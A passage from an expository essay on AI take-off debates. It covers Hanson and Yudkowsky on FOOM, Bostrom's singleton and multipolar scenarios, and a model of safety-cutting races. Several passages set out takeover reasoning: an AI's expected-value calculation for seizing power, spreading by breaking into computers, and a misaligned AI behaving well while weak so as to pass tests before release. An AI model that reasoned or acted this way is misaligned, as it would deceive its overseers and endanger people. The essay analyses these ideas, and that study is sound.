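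Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thought this explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools helped his team work but did not improve their brains.

### Yudkowsky's loop

Yudkowsky argued that the processes that produce improvements have hardly changed until now. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not redesign it. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains are much the same as those of the first farmers. An AI that understood its own program could rewrite the part that makes improvements, then use the new version to look for further changes.

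He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If an investor spends the interest, total earnings grow linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the investor uses it to buy more bonds, growth is proportional to the amount already accumulated, so d*y*/d*t* = *my* and *y* = *e^mt*. As in his 1998 model, he expected technology to grow faster than exponentially once computers that were themselves improving did the research.

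His other comparison was with a pile of uranium, in which each atom that splits can make others split. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. If *k* is below 1, a single improvement leads in the end to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*),

which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. The speed also depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky noted that neutrons in a pile can double in a tenth of a second with *k* at only 1.0006, because more than a thousand generations go by in that time. He thought an AI would either fizzle out or explode, and that a smooth path between the two would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

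Several other things could push an AI over the edge:

- *Hardware.* Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, but an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes by renting computers or breaking into them. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as good at improving itself, that would still be a large jump.
- *Speed.* Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second and processors of the time ran at two billion cycles, so a well-designed program might think much faster than people on a modest cluster.
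- *Insight.* Yudkowsky expected the real explosion once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers.

He thought there were too many possible jumps and bottlenecks to calculate the path, and offered no formula for it.

Hanson called this a new and untested theory and checked it against the past. He argued that if changes to the improving process matter most, human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps look similar in size. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did not help with farming. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was drawing the wrong graph, since we can learn little from growth over time once what produces it starts to change.

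The two also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to use only ideas that had already worked on familiar cases. Yudkowsky asked how anybody could have predicted the arrival of humans that way, and Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence. Hanson's rule guards against persuasive but untested ideas, but someone following it could also miss something really new.

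### Would the gains stay inside one project?

An explosion makes one AI dominant only if the improvements stay with it. To take some invented numbers, suppose each improvement in AI makes 1.2 further ones possible, but a project working alone can find only half of them, because the rest need chips, data or tricks that outsiders have. The world as a whole then has a *k* of 1.2 and takes off, while the lone project has a *k* of 0.6 and stops at a total of 2.5 improvements for every one it began with. So Yudkowsky could be right that there will be an explosion even if Hanson is right that many projects will take part in it.

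Yudkowsky expected little trade between AIs. The AI projects of 2008 had so little in common that a trick which improved one program would not work in another. Even if two copies of the same program each learned what an apple is, they would store the idea in forms the other could not read, so relearning everything would usually be easier than buying it.

Hanson thought this confused a young field with a mature one. He argued that new technologies begin with many different designs and then settle on a few standards, after which people who insist on their own design fall behind. He also accused futurists of dreaming of "autarky", or self-sufficiency, in the form of space colonies, nanofactories and AIs that need nothing from anyone. Real producers, he said, have grown rich by depending on each other.

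Yudkowsky pointed out that ordinary computers do nearly all their own calculations, though sending them to specialised machines elsewhere would be cheap. A nanofactory able to copy itself would be even more self-sufficient. He imagined emulations running ten thousand times as fast as people, so a fifty-minute lead would be worth about a year of research. Today a laboratory that improves a battery by 50 per cent must find somebody to manufacture it. If everybody could rebuild everything at once, generals might have five minutes to decide how the new battery affects the balance of power.

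### Growth modes and the next one

Hanson expected very fast change too. He divided economic history into "growth modes", long periods in which output doubles at a fairly steady rate, separated by short transitions to a much faster rate. He estimated that the foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming economy about every 900, and that the industrial economy doubles about every 15.

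Farming therefore sped up growth by a factor of nearly 280, and industry by a further factor of 60. If the next transition is of similar size, output will double every three weeks to three months. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be predicting a doubling time of about one month, which would make an economy grow about four thousandfold in a year. Hanson added that growth might speed up again within a few years, or run into final limits.

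Three periods are very few to forecast a fourth from, and the pattern cannot be used to predict what the new technology will be. Yudkowsky found it absurd to expect a slightly better drug for the brain and a superintelligence that rewrites itself to produce the same doubling time. Hanson replied that he did not expect the same rate from every invention, and that he meant his figure as an estimate made before anyone knows which invention comes next.

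A doubling time of one month also makes small leads dangerous, as with self-copying factories. If a leader starts six months before its rivals and they gain nothing from its growth, it will be 64 times their size when they start. Hanson's economy stays multipolar only if the leader's suppliers and customers grow with it and rivals soon learn what it knows.

### An economy of copied people

Hanson thought that emulations were somewhat more likely than hand-written AI to bring the next transition, and he described how they might do so. An emulation that could do a job for less than a human wage would be worth trillions of dollars. In his scenario, a serious attempt costs too much at first, but once a project with a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade. Eventually one group produces a sane, cooperative emulation, but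 it is too expensive to be very useful.

News of that success brings in huge investment. Hanson did not expect the leader to be much more than a year ahead, because he could think of only a few ways to copy a brain. Several groups then make many small savings that lower the cost of emulations. The first group to bring the cost well below human wages starts selling, even though this helps rivals learn its methods, because the income is too large to give up. Buyers need months or years to get approval and reorganise their work. Eventually many owners have large numbers of emulations, which help design better computers, and growth settles at the new, faster rate.

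The wage falls because workers can be copied. If a copy of a good accountant costs $5 an hour to run, owners will make more copies as long as accountants earn more than $5. The wage then moves towards $5, even if a human accountant needs $15 to live. Humans would have to live on what they own, and their safety would depend on whether others respected that ownership. Bostrom later used this economic reasoning in his account of a world with many competitors.

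Hanson and Yudkowsky also include Carl Shulman's long attack on the scenario. Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, asked why the leader would choose ordinary workers to copy. He argued that a government could scan a few loyal experts, make millions of copies that share its aims, and test them thoroughly. It could keep them loyal by regularly replacing them with saved earlier versions. Hanson told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", and replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, so early emulations would make poor members of a cartel.

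Shulman's best argument is that humans can stay rich in Hanson's world only if the emulations, who are faster and more numerous, obey the law or their owners. But if people can control emulations that well, a state could use the same control to conquer everybody else. Hanson could reply that it is easier to get emulations to obey property law than to help with a conquest, since ordinary people obey property law every day but often refuse to help with conquests. He would still need to explain how the law would restrain a state that copies only the most obedient emulations.

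The two sides nearly agreed that the effect of brain emulation would depend on how cheap computers were when it arrived. If scanning works while computers are still slow and expensive, the first emulations give nobody a great advantage, and they replace human workers gradually as costs fall. If computers are already cheap when the last technology needed for emulation arrives, the group that develops it can run vast numbers of fast emulations at once. Hanson accepted that such a group could gain enormous wealth, and might turn it into overwhelming military power if it thought it was at war. Yudkowsky accepted that slow emulations would not upset the balance of power. James Miller, an economist who also wrote guest posts, suggested that the two men were talking about different periods, and that both could be right if emulations came well before an intelligence explosion.

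### Does expecting a war help to start one?

Hanson's post *Total Tech Wars* (29 November 2008) dealt with that last danger. He wrote that any new technology produces winners and losers, and that anyone can describe it as a fight to the finish. A side that believes this will share nothing, silence its critics and put everything into winning. Its rivals then have good reason to do the same, so a total war exists once any substantial group believes in it. Hanson asked people to avoid starting such a war through careless talk, and to give a special reason before claiming that one technology is more "winner-take-all" than the others, though he did not want to forbid the subject.

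Yudkowsky replied that this depends on how abruptly the technology advances. If progress is smooth, nobody can pull far ahead, even by keeping secrets. If it is steeper, one competitor can dominate if the others stop sharing but not if they continue, so expectations can decide the outcome. If it comes in sudden jumps, a single discovery lets its owner take over, however much everyone shared before. He put nanotechnology in the second category and AI in the third, and thought Hanson's warning was sound for nanotechnology but came too late for AI.

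He also offered a simple calculation. An unFriendly AI with a decisive lead might get 10 units of whatever it wants by trading, and 1,000 by taking everything. If a failed attempt costs it nothing beyond the lost trade, then it should attack whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. But suppose failure would cost it 1,000 units because others would destroy it. It should then attack only if

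1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) > 10,

which means a chance *p* above 50.5 per cent. Yudkowsky was describing an AI that nobody can resist, so for him *p* was close to 1. In Hanson's world rivals can hit back, and the same greedy AI may prefer to trade.

### The rules that strong parties need

Hanson thought that people cooperate on a large scale because they dislike risk, because fighting destroys the resources they want, and because institutions enforce their bargains. He did not expect the strong to be kind, and thought emulations would leave humans alone mainly because killing them would threaten the institutions that keep the peace among emulations. If a powerful group can seize the property of anyone it finds useless, every other group has to wonder whether it will be next.

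Hanson would have treated AI developers like the owners of pit bulls, who should be able to pay if their dogs hurt the neighbours. Developers would buy insurance, and insurers afraid of large claims would insist on tests and slow the work down when necessary. Developers worried about losing the race could own shares in one another.

Property protects weak people in this way, including the old and the sick, who could not defend their houses by force. But strong groups have also respected property rights among themselves while taking property from outsiders. European settlers in North America enforced contracts with one another and seized the land of the people already living there. The argument is strongest if human and machine holdings are so mixed that nobody can attack one without endangering the other. Insurance also cannot cover a disaster that kills the insurer and everyone with a claim.

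Yudkowsky thought AIs could trade peacefully with one another and still have no place for people. Many AIs might improve at the same pace, reach a compromise and consume the biosphere together. In economics, the law of comparative advantage holds that even a party worse at everything can gain from trade by doing what it is least bad at. He pointed out that this ignores the work of training and checking a partner and the risk of trusting one. An AI that thinks thousands of times as fast as a person would not spend what feels to it like a year explaining an idea in return for a slow and probably wrong answer. He compared humans in such an economy to a country in which nobody can invest or adopt new technology.

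Hanson would have to reply that humans still own things even if nobody wants their labour. A retired person can live on shares without working, but only while those who run the company recognise the shares. So the disagreement about trade becomes one about whether a much stronger party keeps old promises to a weaker one.

### "Singletons Rule OK"

Yudkowsky answered *Total Tech Wars* the next day in a post called *Singletons Rule OK*. He called a technology "winner-take-all" if it tends to give one party the option of becoming a singleton, and he thought a benevolent party could become one without killing, starving or ordering anyone about.

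He said that, for him, the future without a singleton was the "obviously abhorrent" one. If many powers can attack each other, he argued, they will spend huge resources on defence. If nobody assigns rights to the matter and energy in space, he expected a race to grab it, won by whatever copies itself fastest. He also repeated his old worry about captives whom no rescuer can reach.

In 2001, Yudkowsky had argued for a single authority mostly because he expected a fast take-off. Now he wanted one even if he was wrong about speed. In that case, he would try to have emulations set up a constitutional system controlled by majority vote.

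Hanson allowed that people might want a singleton if they could choose its kind, but he feared the war that might be needed to create it. Most people who thought a project could succeed would treat an announced plan to take over the world as an act of war, however kind its aims. Yudkowsky objected that he was writing a computer program and still bought his food at the supermarket. But a foreign government could not verify his intentions, so even a project to build a benevolent AI would create a security dilemma, as missiles do.

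### Facts and values

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about factual questions that evidence could in principle settle: whether intelligence comes from a few insights or many small ones, how fast knowledge leaks, and whether a superior party would respect old property rights.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also seem to have weighed outcomes differently. Hanson described a future of very many poor, hard-working emulations without calling it a disaster. He preferred that they be free and rent their bodies rather than be slaves, but he denied making ethical claims. Yudkowsky thought a future of endless competition would waste the universe, even if the competitors kept the peace. One reader thought Hanson cared more about the total number of satisfied beings, and Yudkowsky more about how well each of them lived. Yudkowsky did not think their real values were far apart.

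The same reader argued that people who are unsure about values have a reason to prefer a singleton, because it can dissolve itself if it turns out to be a mistake, while nobody can recall a wave of colonists who have left for the stars. This helps only if the singleton remains willing to give up power, and people who fear a singleton doubt that it would.

### What later AI says for each side

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, compared their predictions with the AI of its day:

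| Disagreement | Whom the 2023 post favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Would a large hand-written store of facts, such as the Cyc project that Hanson admired, lead to AI? | Yudkowsky | Systems that learn from data surpassed it. |
| Would brain emulations come before AI? | Yudkowsky, by a little | AI advanced quickly while emulations stayed far off. |
| Would AI designs converge, so that learned material could pass between systems? | Hanson | Most leading systems use one design, the transformer, and developers reuse trained parts. |
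| Would an improvement to one AI help others? | Hanson | A better transformer would help with speech, images and text alike. |
| Would clever programs matter more than computing power? | Hanson | The computing used in training doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. |

The post puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, or far ahead if computing power counts heavily. Yudkowsky has claimed that he did better. Readers also disputed several of the scores. Some pointed out that developers usually train each new model from scratch, much as Yudkowsky expected, and that averaging two networks works only if they share their early training. People have also done most of the exchanging of designs and trained parts, whereas the 2008 argument was about AIs trading with each other.

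Computing power matters most to the question of whether one project could race ahead. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human, though he said he had no real numbers behind the guess. If so, a small group could reach superintelligence before anybody noticed. But the systems that arrived needed vast data centres, and their builders had to raise money, buy chips and sell products. Yudkowsky later blamed this heavy use of computing on the limits of the researchers, not on a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, and a sufficiently clever AI might still find a method that needs less computing, but that possibility did not help any small group build the first systems on ordinary computers.

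*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's scenario less relevant than it was in 2008. Emulations would have started with human motives, including habits of respecting law and property. AIs trained from data may lack these motives, so Hanson's argument about shared institutions now needs another reason to expect AIs to respect those institutions.

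General models are also evidence against the economy of specialists that Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson, in which each AI masters one field and only the whole group can do everything a person can. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to replace a biologist could learn many other jobs. Models that write programs, translate and answer questions about medicine fit his expectation better.

But Yudkowsky had also described a scenario that would count partly against his view. Programmers with only partial understanding would use huge amounts of hardware to bring an AI smoothly up to average human ability, with the AI contributing little to its own improvement. Large language models developed in much this way. He ruled out the same smooth progress continuing well past the smartest humans without an intelligence explosion, a prediction that the AI of 2023 could not yet test.

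AI developers have since begun to use their models in research on the next ones, so Yudkowsky's loop now exists in an early form that still involves people. A firm can keep a better training method secret, and the method may help it find another. But the firm needs income to pay for its computers, and anyone who buys access to its model can learn from it. By 2023 hobbyists were improving small models by training them on text from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A firm could prevent this by selling nothing, as UberTool planned to do, but it would need another source of money for its data centres.

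## Bostrom's analysis of a single ruler and of many competitors

Four years before Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one project could outgrow the world, Nick Bostrom gave a reason to fear a world of many powers, even one without war or a sudden take-off. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagined many kinds of digital mind competing peacefully for a very long time. Competition would favor those that reproduced fastest, and he saw no reason to expect them to keep the things that make life worth living.

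### Losing what people value without a war

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, emulations replace parts of their own minds with standard components. An emulation can buy a module that does arithmetic better than the original brain could, and later buy others for planning or managing staff. Each purchase makes it more productive, but after enough of them, the economy may be full of brilliant machinery with nobody conscious left in it. In the other scenario, the minds stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves, because humour, music, play and love take time that a mind without them would spend working and copying itself.

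Evolution produced art and play, but it may not keep them. Bostrom suspected that many of these habits survive because they are hard to fake. Writing a good song, for example, proves that a person has a good brain and energy to spare. Digital minds could instead have an auditor inspect them and publish the result, which would take less effort than writing songs. In *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's later book, one reader objected that men could already show women an accountant's certificate of their wealth and fitness, yet they don't. Someone replied that the first man to try it would look weird, so a wasteful custom can outlast its usefulness.

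When minds compete, one that refuses to give up music leaves fewer descendants. A country could tax or ban the most joyless kinds of mind, but a neighbour that allowed them would outgrow it. Bostrom concluded that the policy would have to cover everyone within reach, and that only a singleton, a single authority with no rivals, could impose it. A singleton could tax minds built only for efficiency, subsidise the kinds of life people value and forbid the creation of some minds. It would have to start before the most efficient competitors became too strong to tax.

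The urgency depends on how much the valued activities cost. Suppose the joyless minds begin with a thousandth of everyone else's wealth and reinvest all their income, while everyone else spends 1 per cent on art and play and therefore grows at 99 per cent of the joyless rate. The two groups become equal after *n* doublings, where

2^(0.01*n*) = 1,000, so *n* ≈ 1,000.

A thousand doublings would take about 15,000 years at one every 15 years, or about 83 years at one a month. But nothing physical can double that many times. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a single atom would reach that number in fewer than 270 doublings. If art and play cost 30 per cent of income instead, the groups become equal after 33 doublings, which takes less than three years at the monthly rate.

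Pleasures that use few resources could therefore outlast a race to grow, provided everyone keeps what they own when the growth ends, but those that use many probably could not. A patient mind could also work as hard as its rivals until the growth stopped and enjoy itself afterwards, although its descendants would have to retain that goal. In an earlier session of the reading group, which Katja Grace (2014) opened with *Superintelligence 7*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano completely rejected Bostrom's picture of evolution. A reader quoted an essay in which Christiano expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. Bostrom claimed only that selection might go badly and that, under some conditions, stopping it would require global coordination. Secure property rights might serve instead of a singleton, but somebody would have to enforce them forever against owners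 who grow at different rates.

### What one authority could coordinate

Bostrom had been using the word "singleton" for some years before he defined it in print. In a mailing-list message, Bostrom (1998) explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds. He cared less about the number of minds than about avoiding waste on a global scale, such as in Hanson's model of a race to colonise space, where the winners are those who burn resources fastest to reach the next star first. A singleton would prevent the race, though his idea left open what it would do with the resources it saved.

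In his later note, Bostrom added arms races, extreme inequality and undesirable evolution to the problems a singleton could solve. If the singleton were a superintelligent machine, it might do this almost invisibly, by enforcing a few background rules and otherwise leaving people alone, as the Sysop was supposed to.

Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not end up as a singleton. His main evidence was that human organisation has grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. The recent trend is mixed, though. The United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193, largely because empires broke up into separate states. He accepted that technology could favour either outcome, since better surveillance would help a central authority and better cryptography would hinder it.

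### The take-off equation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) returned to the question of speed and put it in one line:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. At first the effort comes from the system's builders and from outsiders whose chips and ideas they use. Bostrom calls the point at which most of the effort comes from the system itself the "crossover".

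In a worked example, a system has an ability of 1 on the day it takes over all of its own improvement. Its optimisation power always equals its ability *I*, and time *t* is measured in years. If recalcitrance *R* stays at 1, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*, and ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as ability rises, so that *R* = 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*², which has the same explosive form as the sum Yudkowsky defended in 1998. A third case, for comparison, is one in which each gain makes the next one harder.

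| Recalcitrance | Ability after *t* years | Reaches 2 | Reaches 10 | Reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, *R* = 1 | *e^t* | 8 months | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| Falling, *R* = 1/*I* | 1/(1 − *t*) | 6 months | 11 months | 361 days |
| Rising, *R* = *I* | 1 + *t* | 1 year | 9 years | 99 years |

The same self-improving system could take a year or a century to become a hundred times as capable, depending on how recalcitrance changes. Nobody can measure that in advance, and the equation is true by definition, so Bostrom had to argue about recalcitrance case by case. He thought it would be high for ordinary organisations, which people have been trying to improve for centuries. For AI programs it might be very low if researchers had everything ready except one last insight. A system of roughly human ability might also improve quickly by reading everything people have written, or by running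 on more computers. He expected optimisation power to rise sharply as money and talent came in once AI approached human level, even before crossover. He concluded that a take-off lasting minutes to days, or months to years, was more likely than one lasting decades, though he couldn't rule that out.

The weakest step is reaching crossover while the system is still an ordinary participant in the economy. If a software company makes its product 10 per cent faster, and its own engineers spend 1 per cent of their time waiting for that product, the company's work speeds up by about 0.1 per cent. More money does not bring a project to crossover unless it makes the project's output more useful to itself than everything it gets from the rest of the world. Hanson replied to the book that "intelligence" is a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Some problems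 also get harder very quickly as they grow. If a search has to try every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more choices in the same time.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, reviewed the classic arguments in a 2020 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He thought they assumed a "brain in a box" scenario, in which the world contains only narrow AI until one project suddenly has a machine that can do everything a person can. He found it more natural to expect AI to take over tasks one after another and become more general along the way. People would then have years of experience with weaker systems and their faults. Like Sullivan in 1998, he doubted that self-improvement implies a sudden jump, since the feedback could strengthen gradually. He thought people had placed too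 much weight on such loose arguments, though he didn't claim to have shown that a jump was impossible.

AI development after 2014 fits Garfinkel's picture better than the brain in a box, since developers released a long series of increasingly general models. But a gradual rise in the number of automated tasks can still speed up research rapidly. If machines do 90 per cent of the work in AI research almost instantly and people do the rest at the old pace, research goes ten times as fast. At 99 per cent, it goes a hundred times as fast. The last few tasks therefore matter most, and progress on the early ones is little guide to when the last will be automated. Bostrom's equation doesn't need a sudden jump to produce a rapid rise either, because the falling-recalcitrance curve is smooth throughout.

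### When a lead becomes decisive

A head start matters more in a short take-off. In the worked example with constant recalcitrance, a project that starts six months ahead is always about 1.65 times as capable as its rival. With falling recalcitrance, a rival six months behind has a capability of only 2 when the leader reaches 100. A rival one month behind is at 11, one a week behind is at 34, and one a day behind is at 78. The leader climbs from 10 to 100 in 33 days, so a lead of months is decisive but a lead of a day is not.

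Bostrom looked at past technological races and found gaps of a few months to a few years between the leader and its nearest rival. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb 49 months after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after Sputnik. If gaps in AI are similar, a take-off lasting days would probably leave one project in front, and one lasting decades would leave many. A take-off lasting months or years could have either result. Bostrom thought a leader could extend its lead if ideas leaked slowly or if a larger lead was easier to keep, but could lose the project if a government seized it. Governments could easily monitor large projects but might miss a small one that was secret from the start.

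Christiano contributed a guest section to Grace's post that disputed the whole approach. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because inventors earn more by selling them widely than by keeping them to themselves. A small group also does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

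A commenter named diegocaleiro thought this standard was too high, because a project could steal what it needed or concentrate on defeating armies. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a rich AI firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to rob everyone else without serious consequences. But he conceded that if AI research went from a tiny part of the economy to most of its value before anybody noticed, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent.

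Other readers brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred Spaniards each. But European diseases killed large numbers of the defenders, and local enemies of the empires joined the invaders, which weakens the comparison. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for AI forecasting, replied that an AI could use local allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. But the AI would have to find allies who didn't know or didn't care what it would do afterwards.

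Grace argued that all the copies of an AI program might together outperform humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because thousands of owners might be using them for different purposes. She added that technology usually spreads this way. So even if a program takes off quickly, it may not bring a single power to the top quickly.

Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. A government offered even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would almost certainly refuse, since its members already have a good deal to lose and would gain little from owning a hundred times as much. An AI whose satisfaction rises in proportion to the resources it controls would accept. The United States did not try to conquer the Soviet Union during its four-year nuclear monopoly. This fits Bostrom's account of cautious humans,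 though it is unclear whether the few bombs it had would have been enough.

### Wages, capital and copies

If no project takes over, people would live among many competing AIs and their owners. Bostrom's chapter on that future begins with the horses of the United States, which numbered about 26 million around 1915 and only some 2 million by the early 1950s. Carriages and ploughs had made horses more useful, but cars and tractors then replaced them. Human labour could follow the same course. Hanson modelled this in two stages in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. While computers do only a few jobs, they raise wages by making the remaining human work more valuable. Once they do most jobs, further progress can make wages fall as fast as computer prices.

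Wages could then fall below what a person needs to live on, to the cost of running a machine, as in Hanson's emulation economy. *Superintelligence 17* lists the conditions under which Bostrom expected this: cheap substitutes that arrive quickly, little regulation and well-protected property. Without those conditions, wages might stay higher for longer.

Bostrom allowed for one kind of human work that could last, the work that customers want a human to do. People might go on preferring human athletes, artists, lovers and leaders, as some now pay extra for handmade goods. The economist Tyler Cowen was more hopeful. He expected machines always to increase the value of some people's work, and thought that those who got rich by working with them would employ many others as coaches, companions and personal servants. Total wages could rise even if their share of output fell sharply. If wages now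 make up 60 per cent of output and output grows a hundredfold, wages of only 1 per cent of the new output would be two-thirds higher in total than today's. But this depends on rich customers caring whether their companion is human, because a machine could otherwise take that job too.

When labour earns almost nothing, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, which would include the AIs or the machines they run on. People could still be rich. If output grew a thousandfold and humans owned 1 per cent of the capital, they would receive ten times today's world income. Those who own nothing would depend on charity or redistribution. *Superintelligence 17* includes a proposal for governments to buy every citizen a portfolio of shares at 18, with rules against selling it at once. Korinek (2024), an economist who writes about AI that matches people at all cognitive work, lists inequality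 and income distribution first among eight challenges for economic policy. He treats the shrinking role of labour as a problem for policy to solve, whereas Bostrom was describing what would happen without such a policy.

Bostrom next considers population growth. Suppose every new mind has a right to a share of a common fund. Those who make the most copies of themselves then draw the most from it, and their descendants inherit the tendency to copy. The population grows until each share is barely enough to live on. Human families need decades to multiply this way, but a program can copy itself in minutes. Moving into space would not help for long, because the volume that travellers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a copying population grows exponentially. Bostrom thought that requiring parents to support their offspring from their own resources could prevent this. But somebody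 would have to enforce the rule, and every mind that evaded it would have more descendants.

A commenter under *Superintelligence 17* pointed out that cheap copying also causes problems for democracy. Most people think that every adult should have a vote, that nearly everyone may have children, and that nobody should be able to buy an election. If copies count as children, a rich mind could buy an election by quickly paying for a million adult copies of itself, each with a vote. A society would have to give up one of the three principles, perhaps by refusing votes to digital minds or by rationing copies.

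Bostrom then considered the lives of the digital workers. An employer could find an unusually productive worker, make a rested and cheerful copy of it for each job, delete the copy when the job was done, and start the next day with the same rested copy. The workers might not object, since employers would choose those who didn't mind. Bostrom could not tell whether they would be happy. Employers might find that enthusiasm raises output, or that anxiety does, and they would select whichever was more profitable. As in the 2004 scenarios, leisure might disappear, and the workers might gradually lose consciousness as employers replaced parts of them with cheaper modules. If the workers did suffer, they would do so in enormous numbers, even though the world was formally at peace and getting richer.

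This is a serious objection to a world of many powers, but it assumes little regulation and a long period in which no authority can restrain competition. A group of democracies with most of the world's computers could forbid the worst practices at home and refuse to trade with anyone who allowed them. Competitors abroad would still grow faster if cruelty were profitable, and the outcome would depend on the size of that advantage.

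### How many powers could still become one

Bostrom thought that a multipolar world could still come under a single ruler after surviving the first transition. If brain emulations came first, somebody might later build an AI far superior to them, and this second transition would offer a new chance of conquest. The gap between projects might be smaller in calendar time by then, because fast minds would be watching each other closely, but the take-off could also be shorter.

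Large groups might also grow at the expense of small ones. Human organisations stop growing partly because employees have their own interests and managers have to watch them. A million copies of one worker, each willing to be deleted for the good of the rest, would have less of that problem. Hanson's 2008 objection that even twins fight also applies here. But if copies do stay loyal, an army or a firm made of them could become much larger than any human one before losing efficiency.

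The powers could unite peacefully by treaty. They could all gain from a common authority, because they would save what they would otherwise spend on weapons and on racing each other to colonize space. They would have to agree on how to divide the savings and be sure that nobody was cheating. Bostrom thought advanced AI might help with both, for instance if the parties jointly built a machine to enforce the treaty and could all examine its design. They would then need to know that the machine would enforce the treaty and do nothing else. This is again the problem of building a trustworthy Sysop, except that several wary parties would check the design instead of a single optimistic builder. Such a treaty would also give them more time to check it than a race would.

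### Why a single ruler could be a disaster

Bostrom was sympathetic to coordination but did not trust whoever might do it. He pointed out that when a state ruins its economy or turns cruel, the rest of the world limits the damage. Its people can leave, its neighbours may invade, overtake it or serve as an example to its reformers, and inventions made elsewhere eventually get in. None of this can happen under a bad singleton, because it has no outside world. It might also use surveillance and mind control to suppress every opponent for ever. A good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping different societies inside it, but a bad one would have no reason to.

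Like Hanson, Bostrom thought that an attempt to create a singleton by force could start the war it was meant to prevent. Trying to stop a singleton from forming could be just as dangerous in some circumstances.

*Superintelligence* gave a further reason to fear a machine in that position. Bostrom argued that great intelligence can go with almost any goal, including a pointless one such as making as many paperclips as possible. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off. A superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would therefore have a reason to take control, and in a fast take-off it would have the means. It would also have a reason to behave well while it was weak. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's wisdom tournaments, because an AI that understood the purpose of the test could pass it and change its behaviour after release. Bostrom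 accepted much of the case for a single authority, but he thought the most likely way of putting a machine in that role would by default end in disaster.

Some people might want several AIs for this reason, and Bostrom acknowledged that a multipolar outcome could be a deliberate safety measure. But Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson applies here too, since several AIs with the wrong aims may reach an agreement that leaves humans out. Having several AIs helps only if at least some of them care about people or depend on them.

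### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models the race that Sandberg had feared, among builders who expect the first AI to win everything. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ* with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losing teams' safety levels.

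A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds a risk of *ε*/*n* that the team wins and causes a disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

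*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at 1 if that figure is higher.

Suppose instead that every team knows every team's capability, and that the strongest leads the next by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which would also be its payoff. Staying behind gives it *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader has cut its safety to Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster to stay in front.

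There is also a middle case in which each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

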